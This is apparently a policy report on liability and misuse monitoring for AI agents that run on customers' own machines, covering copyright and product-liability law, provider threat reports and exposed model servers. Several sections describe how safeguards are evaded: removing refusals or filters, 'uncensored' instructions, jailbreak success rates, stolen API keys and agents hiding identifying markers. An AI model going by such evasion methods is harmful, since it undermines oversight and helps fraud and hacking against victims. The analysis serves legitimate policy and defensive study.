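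Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. The exemption probably covers the OpenClaw foundation, a non-profit that gives its program away, though a court would have to look at what else the foundation does. A company that sells a device with the same program installed is not exempt and is liable for defects in the program. Software supplied at no charge can still count as commercial if users provide personal data in exchange for it.

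Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. The new directive drops the 1985 rules' €500 threshold for property damage and no longer lets countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries, which the old rules allowed at no less than €70 million.

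The directive does not cover purely financial loss. A widow who sends her savings to an agent posing as a suitor therefore cannot use it to recover the money, and the economic loss rule would probably defeat her claim in much of the United States. A company whose network an agent breaks into cannot use the directive either. Both would have to sue under national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

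## Does a seller reduce its liability by giving up oversight?

Giving up oversight can reduce a seller's liability for some claims but not all. The EU's product liability directive can hold a seller responsible for updates within its control, which gives sellers a reason to keep less control. Under US copyright law, a seller that cannot supervise its customers avoids vicarious liability, and one that never sees their requests is less likely to acquire the knowledge that other claims require. But not seeing those requests is no defense to a claim that the agent was unsafe when the seller shipped it, and courts may treat a seller that deliberately avoids knowing about misuse as if it knew.

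### Control and profit

Vicarious liability began with employers, who are responsible for wrongs their employees commit at work. Copyright law extended it to any business that has the right and ability to supervise an infringer and profits directly from the infringement. The business can be liable even if it doesn't know about the infringement, as the Congressional Research Service notes. *Cox* concerned only contributory liability, so it did not change this rule, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

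The best-known example is the Ninth Circuit's 2001 decision against the music-sharing service Napster, which the casebook chapter *Secondary Liability for Copyright Infringement & Safe Harbors in the Digital Age* reproduces. Songs stayed on users' computers and passed directly between them, but Napster's servers kept a searchable index of the file names, users had to register, and the company reserved the right to close any account for any reason. Napster could therefore find infringing songs and exclude the people offering them. It also had a financial interest, because its future revenue depended on attracting users and a larger choice of music attracted more.

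The court held that the *Sony* defence does not apply to vicarious liability, so Napster could not defeat this claim by showing that its service had lawful uses. A company that reserves a power to police its users must use it "to its fullest extent". However, Napster only had to police what it could see through its system. It could read file names but not the songs, so its duty was limited to the index.

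Grokster and StreamCast had no such index. A search on Grokster's program went to a "supernode", another user's computer that temporarily listed the files available nearby. Some versions of StreamCast's program passed the search from one user to the next. In 2004 the Ninth Circuit ruled that neither company could supervise its users, so neither was vicariously liable. It rejected the argument that they should have redesigned their software to gain control, and held that "turning a blind eye" is not a separate ground for liability. The Supreme Court overturned the judgment a year later because of evidence, including the companies' marketing, that they had induced infringement. It did not decide the vicarious claim.

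A fully local agent that requires no account or licence check is like Grokster's program. A hosted agent gives its provider more control than Napster had, because the provider can read users' requests, while Napster could see only file names. Vicarious liability requires direct profit from the infringement as well as control. The jury in *Cox* also found the company vicariously liable, but the appeal court reversed that finding because Cox did not profit directly from its subscribers' infringement. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review this part of the case.

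A copyright owner can prove direct profit by showing that infringement attracted customers, even if not most of them, or kept them subscribing. Ben Anderson, who studied the problem as a law student at New York University, doubts that a free tier would protect an AI company, because some people who come to infringe will later pay. A seller that charges once for a general-purpose device has a better defence, unless buyers chose the device because it could infringe.

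### Choosing not to know

Aimster, another file-sharing service, encrypted its users' messages so that it could not see which songs they exchanged. Its owner, John Deep, argued that he therefore lacked the knowledge that contributory infringement then required. Posner (2003) rejected this argument in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation*, writing for a federal appeals court. He reasoned that "willful blindness is knowledge" because someone who strongly suspects wrongdoing and takes steps to avoid confirming it is as guilty as someone who knows.

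Deep's case had other weaknesses. Aimster charged for a club that made it easier to download the "top 40" songs and apparently offered no evidence that anyone used the system lawfully, according to Princeton CITP's *Aimster Loses*. Posner stressed that encryption protects privacy and that offering it does not by itself make a provider liable. The seller of a local agent can make the same argument about keeping prompts on customers' own machines.

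The Supreme Court defined wilful blindness more precisely in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its appearance. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him about the copying, and he failed to find SEB's patent.

Under the Court's test, a defendant is wilfully blind only if it believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate action to avoid learning of it. A defendant that merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk is reckless, and one that should have noticed the risk but did not is negligent. The Court found ample evidence that Pentalpha had been wilfully blind.

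A seller that ships an agent without usage reports will rarely meet this test. It may be sure that some buyer will commit fraud, but it has no reason to suspect a particular one, and deciding not to build a reporting system differs from avoiding a known fact. A seller would be acting much like Pentalpha if error reports suggested that one customer was running hundreds of fake bank websites and a manager ordered engineers to delete the web addresses before anyone read them.

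Wilful blindness is only a substitute for knowledge. After *Cox*, knowing about a customer's infringement is not enough for contributory copyright liability, so being wilfully blind to it should not be enough either. In Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, the law professor Justin Hughes doubts that a wilful blindness standard like trademark law's would now succeed in copyright.

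Willful blindness can still expose a seller to liability under trademark law and under criminal statutes that require knowledge. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) suggested that the *Global-Tech* test for willful blindness could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

### Ignoring specific notices

A seller cannot easily claim ignorance once victims write to it. Photographer Michael Grecco's company alleged that it had sent Twitter takedown notices for 111 photographs and that Twitter had done nothing. On 31 March 2026, six days after *Cox*, Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong let claims of direct, contributory and vicarious infringement proceed, although 38 of the photographs were outside the time limit. She rejected inducement because failing to remove a photograph does not show an aim to promote infringement.

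In a footnote, the judge distinguished *Cox* on the ground that Twitter had received details of the infringing material and taken no action. Goldman (2026), in *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?*, finds this unconvincing because Cox had also received a great many notices. He also points out that the judge applied the old test of knowledge and material contribution, and suspects she had written most of her opinion before the Supreme Court ruled.

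Frankfurt Kurnit offers a more sympathetic reading, in which Cox tried to discourage infringement while Twitter allegedly ignored it. That difference is real, but the Supreme Court did not make liability depend on it. A better distinction is that Twitter displayed the photographs on its own service and could remove them individually, whereas Cox could only cut off a whole connection.

The vicarious claim against Twitter is less certain than the ruling implies. In 2024 a different court dismissed music publishers' vicarious claim against the same company, by then called X, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. X Corp* (2024). Vague complaints may also fail. In 2025 a California judge found Grecco's allegations against TikTok inadequate because he did not say when he had sent his notices or how they identified the photographs.

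*Grecco* matters to the seller of a fully local agent mainly if the seller also hosts something. If a publisher complains that a customer's agent is copying e-books, the seller has no copy to take down. But if the complaint is about a book-copying skill in the seller's own repository, the seller can remove the skill, and ignoring the complaint would be risky.

### Does the law reward a lack of oversight?

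In 2025, before the Supreme Court decided *Cox*, Anderson argued that copyright law gave AI developers a bad incentive to give up oversight. Unlike Sony after it sold a Betamax, the provider of a hosted model can filter requests, change the model and close accounts. Judge Stein had cited this kind of "ongoing relationship" when he let the New York Times's contributory infringement claim against OpenAI and Microsoft proceed despite the *Sony* defence. OpenAI's terms of use, which let it suspend users who could cause harm, are also evidence of the control that vicarious liability requires.

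A developer that publishes its model and has no further contact with users avoids both problems. Anderson concluded that the rules may "reward a lack of oversight" and penalise companies that supervise their products.

His remedy, "reasonable alternative design-plus", would replace the *Sony* test with one based on product liability. A court would ask whether the developer could have adopted a feasible design that reduced infringement without making the model much less useful. The "plus" covers the developer's policies, such as attacking its own model to find weaknesses, cutting off repeat infringers and allowing outside researchers to test the product. He suggested Congress could combine this duty with some protection from vicarious liability, so developers would not be penalised for staying in contact with users.

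Only part of Anderson's analysis still holds after *Cox*. The Court protected an internet provider even though it had a continuing relationship with its subscribers, so a developer with such a relationship no longer loses the defence against contributory liability. The newspapers have since dropped the claim that Judge Stein had allowed. Vicarious liability still gives developers an incentive to give up oversight, because the power to close accounts can count against a company that profits from infringement.

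Anderson's remedy is now harder to adopt. He thought judges were more likely than Congress to introduce it, but in *Cox v. Sony* the Supreme Court refused to extend contributory liability beyond inducement and tailored products. Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music* describes the decision as curtailing "should-have-done-more" theories, and Anderson's is one of them. Congress could still enact the remedy, but AI companies have less reason to support it, because they would accept a new duty of care in return for protection only from the one form of secondary copyright liability that *Cox* left unchanged.

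### Software that nobody can control

A developer can also give up control permanently. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, the cryptocurrency privacy service that Roman Storm helped create, barring Americans from using it. Six users sued, and in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the sanctions could not cover the service's unchangeable core programs.

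The 1977 sanctions law lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. The court reasoned that nobody could own these programs, because nobody could alter them, delete them or stop others from using them. It said updating the law was a job for Congress.

The ruling helped people who wanted to use the software but did little for its developers. A jury convicted Storm on a licensing charge the following August, after prosecutors had emphasised what the founders still controlled. The ruling also depended on the meaning of the word "property" in one statute.

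A local agent differs from Tornado Cash because each buyer can delete or alter their copy, and the seller usually still decides whether to supply more. An open-weight model comes closer to Tornado Cash, because its developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. But claims about unsafe design and bans on selling a tool concern the decision to release it, so they can still apply after the developer loses control of it.

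### What each retained control does

A seller can keep some oversight powers and give up others, and these choices affect its liability in different ways.

| Control | How it can raise exposure | How it can lower exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | EU product liability for a danger left in place; a stronger US duty to warn | Lets the seller repair a dangerous design |
| Usage reports | Knowledge relevant to trademark, accomplice and some English criminal claims | Evidence that customers mostly use the agent lawfully |
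| Remote shut-off | Vicarious copyright liability, if the seller also profits directly | Lets the seller stop supplying a known wrongdoer |
| Skill store | Copyright liability for hosted skills | May qualify for legal protections that cover online hosts |
| Customer identification | Links a known wrong to a known buyer | Lets the seller deliver warnings and exclude repeat offenders |

Updates add little to a seller's risk of vicarious copyright liability. In *Grokster*, the Ninth Circuit considered it irrelevant that the companies might have been able to upgrade software on other people's computers. Updates create more risk under product liability law. Under the Restatement, a US seller that learns of a serious danger after the sale may have to warn buyers, depending partly on whether it can identify and reach them. A seller with a working update channel would find it hard to justify not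 warning them. An update is also new conduct, so a seller that uses one to remove a model's refusals cannot defend itself by pointing to the safer version it originally sold.

How usage reports affect a seller's liability depends on what they contain. A seller learns nothing about fraud from a count of crashes. A report that includes prompts may show that a particular customer is committing fraud, and in *Taamneh* the Supreme Court said that strong evidence of knowledge can make up for weaker evidence of assistance. In England, the same report could establish that the seller believed a crime would happen. Anonymous totals are safer for the seller because they can show that most use is lawful without identifying a wrongdoer, but they are of little use for stopping a particular fraud.

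A remote shut-off is the clearest evidence that a seller controls an agent, particularly if the contract lets the seller use it for any reason. But the limit in *Napster* helps a seller that can disable an agent without seeing what it does. Such a seller has no records to search, so its practical duty may begin only when it receives a specific and credible complaint. A monthly subscription makes its position worse, because the seller keeps earning money from a customer it could have cut off. In a trademark case, however, a shut-off helps a seller that promptly uses it to stop supplying an infringer.

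A skill store puts the seller in the position of an online host. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act's safe harbour protects hosts from liability if they meet conditions that include removing infringing material after notice and excluding repeat infringers. A host can lose that protection if it profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to control it.

Courts generally require more control than the power to delete material. In *Perfect 10 v. Cybernet*, which Anderson discusses, the court found enough control because the company screened the websites in its network, gave them detailed advice on layout and content, and monitored their images. A store that checks skills for viruses exercises much less control, but one that edits each skill, decides how it should work and takes a commission is closer to Cybernet. A seller may therefore weaken its protection against copyright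 claims by selecting its skills more carefully.

Knowing customers' names adds little risk by itself, because a sales record doesn't show what the buyer did. The names matter more when combined with evidence of a wrong. The notices in *Cox* did not identify the infringers, a gap that Justice Sotomayor called "fatal" to a claim of aiding and abetting. A claim against a seller that knows of a fraud and which customer committed it would not have that gap. Names also let a seller warn buyers of a danger and refuse further sales to someone who has already misused the product.

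### Why some oversight can help

A seller that avoids oversight for fear of learning about misuse may overlook how oversight can help its defence. In *Cox*, the U.S. Supreme Court counted the company's warnings, suspensions and terminations as evidence that it had discouraged infringement. The record companies pointed to employees' frustration with infringement notices and reluctance to lose subscribers' payments, but this did not prove inducement. Even an imperfect programme can therefore help show that a seller did not want its customers to break the law.

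Cox's defence did not depend on its policy of responding to infringement, and Sotomayor observed that the company was now free to abandon that policy. *Cox* gives a seller less reason to fear monitoring copyright infringement, but very little incentive to start.

Product law gives sellers more incentive to keep a way to update their agents. American courts do not generally require a seller to recall a defective product unless a statute or government agency does. But a victim could argue that an agent was defectively designed because it could not be repaired, and that secure updates were a reasonable alternative. This argument is untested for local agents, and it works only if an update would have prevented the harm, which it would not if a fraudster refused to install it.

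EU law is more demanding. The Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties are due to apply from December 2027, requires manufacturers of most products with digital elements to fix security weaknesses during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. The Act is aimed at attackers who exploit a product rather than owners who misuse it, but a commercial seller that deliberately makes its agent impossible to update will have difficulty complying. If the missing updates cause the kind of damage the Act is meant to prevent, a court may also presume that the agent was defective under the product liability directive.

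### A safe harbour for careful sellers

Legislators have dealt with a similar incentive to avoid oversight before. In 1991 a federal judge in New York ruled that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it had not reviewed. Four years later, a state judge held that its rival Prodigy could be liable as a publisher, partly because it screened users' posts.

Congress reversed that result in 1996 with section 230, which also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Similarly, hosts do not lose their protection under the EU's Digital Services Act merely because they voluntarily search for illegal content. A skill store could benefit from these rules, but they were not written for an agent running on its owner's computer.

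The copyright safe harbour is a poor model for local agents too. Anderson notes that the safe harbour's definition of a service provider excludes models that run entirely on local hardware. Its takedown procedure also suits AI tools badly. A publisher usually finds an infringing copy on the website where a user posted it, not in the private session where a model produced it, so it has nothing to ask the model's provider to remove.

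A Texas law in force since January 2026 prohibits developing or deploying AI with the aim of encouraging crime, among other things, and leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. A company has a defence if someone else misused its system, or if it discovered a violation through its own testing. The testing defence rewards companies for looking for problems, but the law does not protect them from lawsuits by victims under other laws. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have gone further by giving developers certified by private standards bodies a defence in some injury cases, but the bill stalled in committee that year.

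A safe harbour for sellers of local agents would need conditions that sellers can meet without watching their customers. To qualify, a seller might have to test whether the default model will help with serious crimes, ship safeguards that withstand ordinary tampering, offer updates, and respond to specific complaints about the skills it hosts. The law would then not treat any of these steps as evidence of control or guilty knowledge. This would remove much of the incentive that Anderson criticised while preserving customers' privacy.

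Protection from liability should not extend to a seller that encourages misuse. Otherwise a company could advertise an agent for cloning online shops and escape liability because its virus scanner was certified. Failure to qualify for protection should not prove that a seller did anything wrong, since a supplier of uncensored models to security testers may have good reasons for leaving out a required filter. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act already has such a rule about failure to qualify, and the Supreme Court relied on it in *Cox*.

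The hardest choice is how specific to make the conditions. A fixed list of safeguards gives sellers certainty but can become outdated within months, while a duty to take "reasonable precautions" leaves them as uncertain as they are under negligence law. A regulator could update the list, though large companies might persuade it to require tests that small sellers cannot afford.

Complete immunity would also leave some victims uncompensated even when the seller had ignored an obvious and inexpensive improvement. A better compromise would presume that a compliant seller took reasonable care but let the victim prove otherwise. This would give careful sellers some protection, and a seller that learned its approved filter had stopped working would still have a reason to fix it.

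## What misuse monitoring is lost when agents run locally, and what can replace it?

When an agent's model runs on the customer's own computer, no hosting company can notice a criminal's requests, connect them with other accounts or cut him off. Banks, websites and victims' security teams can still catch some of the resulting crimes, but usually later, and each sees only the part that reaches its own systems.

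### What hosted providers do

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company handles misuse of Claude. Detection tools, staff and outside partners flag suspicious activity, and investigators review it to work out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who the user is. They then ban the accounts involved and use what they learned to improve the company's safeguards.

Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It banned other accounts too, but chose these because it knew enough about the attackers' techniques. About two-thirds of them had used AI to make attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The figures do not measure how many criminals Anthropic missed or how many honest customers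 it banned by mistake.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some involved suspected associates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it. They broke into one software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, using AI agents for nearly all of the work. Anthropic banned the accounts, added measures to detect the same people if they returned, and contacted authorities, other companies and victims. A bank or a hacked company could not have done all of this, because each would have known only about its own losses.

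Monitoring of hosted agents can miss misuse too. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, codes that identify a paying customer's software, so the activity at first looked to Anthropic like that of the keys' owners.

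According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), criminals also seldom stick to one platform and sometimes use several companies' models at different stages, so each provider may see only part of a scheme. The cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) include romance scams and covert political influence campaigns.

When only the agent software runs locally, the model's host can still do most of the misuse monitoring. If the model runs locally too, the agent's seller may hear about a fraud only from the police or a victim, and cannot check whether other customers are doing the same thing.

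### Counting exposed model servers

Researchers cannot look inside a fully local agent, but they can find some of the model servers that people have left open to the internet. The largest count comes from the security research group SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys. They looked for Ollama, a free program that runs models on the user's own hardware. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the same machine, but changing one setting opens it to everyone without a password.

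SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that 293 days of scanning found 175,108 different servers in 130 countries. The scans recorded the models and abilities each server advertised. About 48% advertised that their models could call tools. At least 201 had standard "uncensored" instructions that told the model to drop its restrictions. The true number could be higher, because the scans recorded only the instructions that servers revealed.

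The total of 175,108 overstates the size of the problem on any given day. More than a third of the servers appeared in only one observation, while about 23,000 appeared more than 100 times and produced most of the activity. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned for the same program every day for a year and counted 152,137 internet addresses in all, but only about 13,000 on an average day. More than a quarter of the addresses appeared on just one day. The number of addresses is also an imperfect measure of the number of machines, because a home connection's address can change.

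The SentinelLABS study is weak evidence about typical local agents. The scan misses owners who keep the default setting, so the servers it finds mostly belong to people who made a mistake or wanted remote access. Some of these servers may run only a student's chatbot. The tool-calling figure describes what the models could do and does not prove that anyone had connected them to tools.

The study also doesn't measure misuse, because it recorded only what the servers offered and not what their owners did with them. The 201 servers with uncensored instructions are about one in 870 of the total, and novelists or security testers may have set up some of them. The study does show that strangers can reach thousands of capable models and that no company checks how they use them.

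### Documented misuse of self-hosted models

*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a case that the security company Sysdig observed in June 2026. A stranger found an open Ollama server and used its model to run an automated hacking tool. The tool looked for weaknesses in a target, planned how to exploit them and tried to break in, with the model making the decisions at each step. The first session lasted about eight and a half hours. Two days later the same person returned with an improved version of the tool.

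Every target was on a private network, and some of the addresses matched those of a well-known hacking practice site. The user may have been a criminal preparing for real attacks or someone building a legitimate testing product. Clark says the user's intention is unclear, but points out that using another person's server without permission is itself illegal.

Zenity Labs recorded a clearer case using sensors it had placed on exposed model servers. Someone used one of the servers to direct an agent at the website of an established French auction business, and repeatedly told the agent to try again. The sensors blocked the attempt.

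In both cases, the person misusing the model was apparently a stranger who had not bought or installed it. The server's owner would normally be a victim, paying for the electricity and computing power the stranger used. The cases are therefore weak evidence about how an agent seller's customers behave, but they confirm that a self-hosted model can drive an attack with no hosted provider to notice it.

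### The selection problem

Sysdig captured the hacking tool's instructions because it could observe the server. Clark contrasts this with an attack from the previous month, in which an AI agent reached a company's internal database. That agent's model ran somewhere Sysdig could not observe, so Sysdig's researchers could reconstruct the agent's actions but not its instructions.

Nearly all the evidence on AI misuse is skewed toward hosted models because misuse of local ones is harder to detect. Suppose that 1,000 fraudsters use hosted models and another 1,000 use local ones. The hosting companies catch 300 of the first group, and the police find five of the second when they seize computers for other reasons. If all these cases were published, reports would contain 60 times as many cases of hosted misuse as local misuse, even though both were equally common.

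The long reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the small number of reports about local models, therefore do not show that hosted models are more dangerous or that local models are safe. Anthropic says that it published its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so the public record is selective even for hosted services.

Police could provide better evidence, because the agent's transcripts on a seized computer often show which model a fraudster used. If police forces recorded this routinely, researchers could compare hosted and local misuse among people caught in the same way. The sample would still leave out people who were never caught, but it would not depend on whether a model company had been monitoring use.

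### How much does the capability gap matter?

Losing central monitoring would matter less if local models were much weaker than hosted ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap in time, by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Closed-model developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case the real gap is longer.

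The gap appears to be wider in cybersecurity. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the research group Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months. The top open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between closed models released in March and April. They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap in its own tests, of four to seven months for recent models, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

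Many home computers cannot run the best open-weight models. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, the weights alone would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. The buyer of a small agent device is more likely to use a model hundreds of times smaller. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards trail the best models by a year or less. A criminal with money can shorten that delay by renting a server to run a larger model.

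A delay of several months before anyone can download a model with advanced hacking abilities can help defenders prevent cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated attacks on its own, only to selected organisations that defend important software. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that they used the head start to find more than 10,000 weaknesses. By September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Anthropic had judged to have strong abilities of the same kind.

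The gap does much less to prevent ordinary fraud. A romance scam needs fluent, patient messages, and models that fit on a laptop can already write them. Even the serious cases in Anthropic's September report almost all involved its less powerful models. The company credits this partly to stronger safeguards on its best models, but it also means criminals did a great deal of damage without using those models.

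Researchers disagree about how much harm capable open-weight models have done so far. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that there was "little public evidence that much has changed" more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. After a wave of critical software flaws came to light in October, he largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence of harm, because defenders can repair a flaw once it is disclosed. In a more worrying experiment, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

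### The privacy case for local agents

To look for criminals, a hosted provider must be able to read everybody's requests. Requests to an agent can reveal far more than web searches, because the agent may handle its owner's medical letters, bank statements and private messages. The owner has to trust that the provider's staff will behave, that hackers will not get in and that no court will demand the records. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright lawsuit brought by newspapers, although most of the people who wrote them had nothing to do with the case.

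Even accurate monitoring would wrongly flag many honest people. Suppose one customer in 10,000 uses an agent for serious crime, and a detector flags 99% of criminals and 1% of everyone else. Among a million customers, it flags 99 of the 100 criminals and 9,999 innocent people, so about 99% of those it flags have done nothing wrong. Human investigators can clear most of the innocent people, but only by reading their conversations.

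Local models have other advantages. The Decoder reports that AISI calls the misuse of open-weight models "a persistent and irreversible risk" but also recognises that users can adapt them, save money and rely on a model that no provider can alter or shut down. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) lists cost, data privacy and control as the reasons organisations adopt them. Some people have no hosted alternative. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, without a signal.

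These benefits are large and reach many people who will never harm anybody. They do not cancel the harm to victims, who never agreed to be put at risk for someone else's privacy. But a replacement for central monitoring should not simply send every prompt back to the seller, because that would recreate the surveillance customers wanted to avoid, and a serious criminal would disable the reporting before misusing the agent.

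### Substitutes for central monitoring

The table compares seven measures that could do part of the work.

| Measure | What it can stop or reveal | How a criminal can avoid it | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-device filter | Harmful requests by people who keep the seller's settings | Remove it or use another model | None if it sends nothing back |
| Reviewed skills | Harmful skills in the seller's store | Write a skill privately | Very low |
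| Buyer checks | Sales to known offenders | Use a false identity, a second-hand device or free software | Identity records for every buyer |
| Agent identification | Misbehaviour by agents that declare themselves | Remove the label | Low if it names the product, high if it names the owner |
| Checks by banks | Suspicious payments | Ask for cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency | Low, since banks already hold the records |
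| Checks by websites | Fake accounts, bulk messages and attempted break-ins | Work slowly and across many sites | More tracking of all visitors |
| Checks by network operators | Exposed servers and some large attacks | Keep the model private and encrypt traffic | Low for scanning, high for inspecting traffic |

### Filters and reviewed skills

An on-device filter checks requests or planned actions before the agent carries them out. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that no lab can enforce a guardrail after people have downloaded the weights, so the filter mainly restrains customers who lack the skill or patience to remove it.

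Most of the available tests measure refusals that a developer trained into the model. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM's developer, and benefits from this comparison. But SaferAI, a non-profit, found a similar weakness in the earlier GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's hacking and risky biology tasks. These results show how little protection some popular models come with, but not how well a separate filter would work if its seller had put real effort into it.

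A filter also needs updates as people discover ways around it, and owners of local software often do not install them. Xu and colleagues tracked servers running versions of Ollama with any of five known security flaws. Depending on the flaw, they saw upgrades at only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses during the study. The true rate is probably higher, because some owners may have upgraded and changed address at the same time, but a seller should not count on people updating by hand. Automatic updates would help, though keeping the ability to change the software after sale can also affect the seller's legal position.

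Reviewing skills before they enter a store takes away almost none of customers' privacy, since the reviewer reads the publisher's code and not the customer's data. It can keep ready-made fraud kits away from people who could not build their own, but more capable criminals will not need the store. One Russian-speaking espionage group in Anthropic's report wrote its own skills for Claude, and its human members spent much of their time refining them. Criminals can also use harmless-looking skills, such as a bulk-email skill that can send either a club newsletter or a scam.

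### Buyer checks and agent identification

A seller could verify customers' identities before the sale and refuse known offenders. This works only for commercial products, so it would not stop somebody who downloads OpenClaw and an open-weight model for free. Criminals can also cheat identity checks. One Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report used automation to pass checks at online exchanges and marketplaces and collect verified accounts. He also tricked other people into completing genuine checks and then took over the verified sessions.

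Checking buyers makes more sense for a narrow product with a professional market. A company that sells an agent with a ready-made kit for attacking networks could reasonably ask for proof that the buyer works in security. Requiring a passport from everyone who wants an agent to manage their calendar would prevent little crime and would create a large store of identity documents for thieves to steal.

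Agent identification would require an agent to tell websites and other services that it is software, perhaps with a digital signature from its maker. A website could then block a product that repeatedly misbehaved, or report the problem to the seller. If the identification also named the owner, websites could trace each person's activity across the internet, so identifying only the product is a better starting point.

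Labelling is weak against criminals, who will not label their agents. In the case that Zenity Labs recorded, the agent's instructions prohibited names or markers that could identify the tool in its requests to the website. A website could treat unlabelled agents with more suspicion, but it first has to recognise them. SentinelLABS points out that websites tend to trust home internet addresses as belonging to human visitors. An agent that operates an ordinary browser on its owner's home connection can therefore be hard to tell from the owner.

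### Banks, websites and network operators

Defences at the point of harm have an advantage over all the seller's measures, because they work whichever model the criminal used. A bank can notice that a customer who normally spends £50 at a time is sending £20,000 to a new account, without knowing whether a person, a hosted agent or a local one persuaded her to do it. UK banks also have a financial reason to stop such payments. Since October 2024, they have had to reimburse most individuals who are tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. There seems to be little public evidence on how well banks detect scams run by agents.

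Websites and companies can look for fake accounts, repeated password guesses and messages sent faster than a person could type. Anthropic's report suggests that such detection will become harder. When a security product recognised the Russian-speaking group's malware, the group's agents automatically rebuilt the malware until the product no longer recognised it. Defences that recognise a particular program will be less effective against an attacker who can replace it within hours. Limits on behaviour, such as how many strangers a new account may contact in a day, are harder to escape by rewriting code.

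Network operators can do the most about exposed model servers. Xu and colleagues found that the five networks with the most exposure belong to cloud or hosting companies, which know who their customers are and could warn them. Home connections are harder to deal with, and SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of between 16% and 19% of servers, depending on the method. Closing exposed servers would protect their owners and deprive criminals of free computing power, but it would not stop a fraudster who runs a model privately at home, because the conversation between the agent and the model never crosses the operator's network.

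Losing the host's monitoring can also delay detection. Suppose a fully local agent spends a month courting a widow and 50 other people for their savings. A company hosting the model might have noticed the pattern in the first week. The widow's bank has nothing to examine until she sends money, and by then she may insist that the payment is genuine. The dating site where the agent met her is the closest substitute for the host, because it can see one account sending similar messages to 50 people. It loses that view of her conversation once the agent persuades her to move to an encrypted messaging app.

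## Who answers for harm when the model's developer, its modifier, the seller and the user are different parties?

A user who deliberately harms someone with an agent is liable for it, but he may be anonymous, abroad or penniless. His victim then has to seek compensation from the agent's suppliers. Often several suppliers each provided one part, and most have never dealt with one another.

### One device and its suppliers

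Suppose a company sells a $900 computer as a private home assistant. A man buys one and has its agent work out where his former partner now lives. He goes there and injures her. Because her injury is physical, the economic loss rule does not block her claims.

The seller wrote almost none of the software. A large laboratory trained the language model and published its weights. A hobbyist using a pseudonym removed the model's refusals, which takes little time or computing power, and uploaded the altered copy to a model-sharing site. A non-profit gives away the agent software, and someone else wrote a skill that searches public records for people's addresses. The seller chose these parts, installed them and put its name on the box.

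| Party | What it knows | What it controls | What it earns | Can the victim find and sue it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | Its own test results, but nothing about this buyer | Training and safeguards, until release | Often nothing from this copy | Easy to find, perhaps abroad; can blame whoever removed the refusals |
| Modifier | That the refusals are gone | The altered copy, until others download it | Usually nothing, or donations | Only if the download site has a real name |
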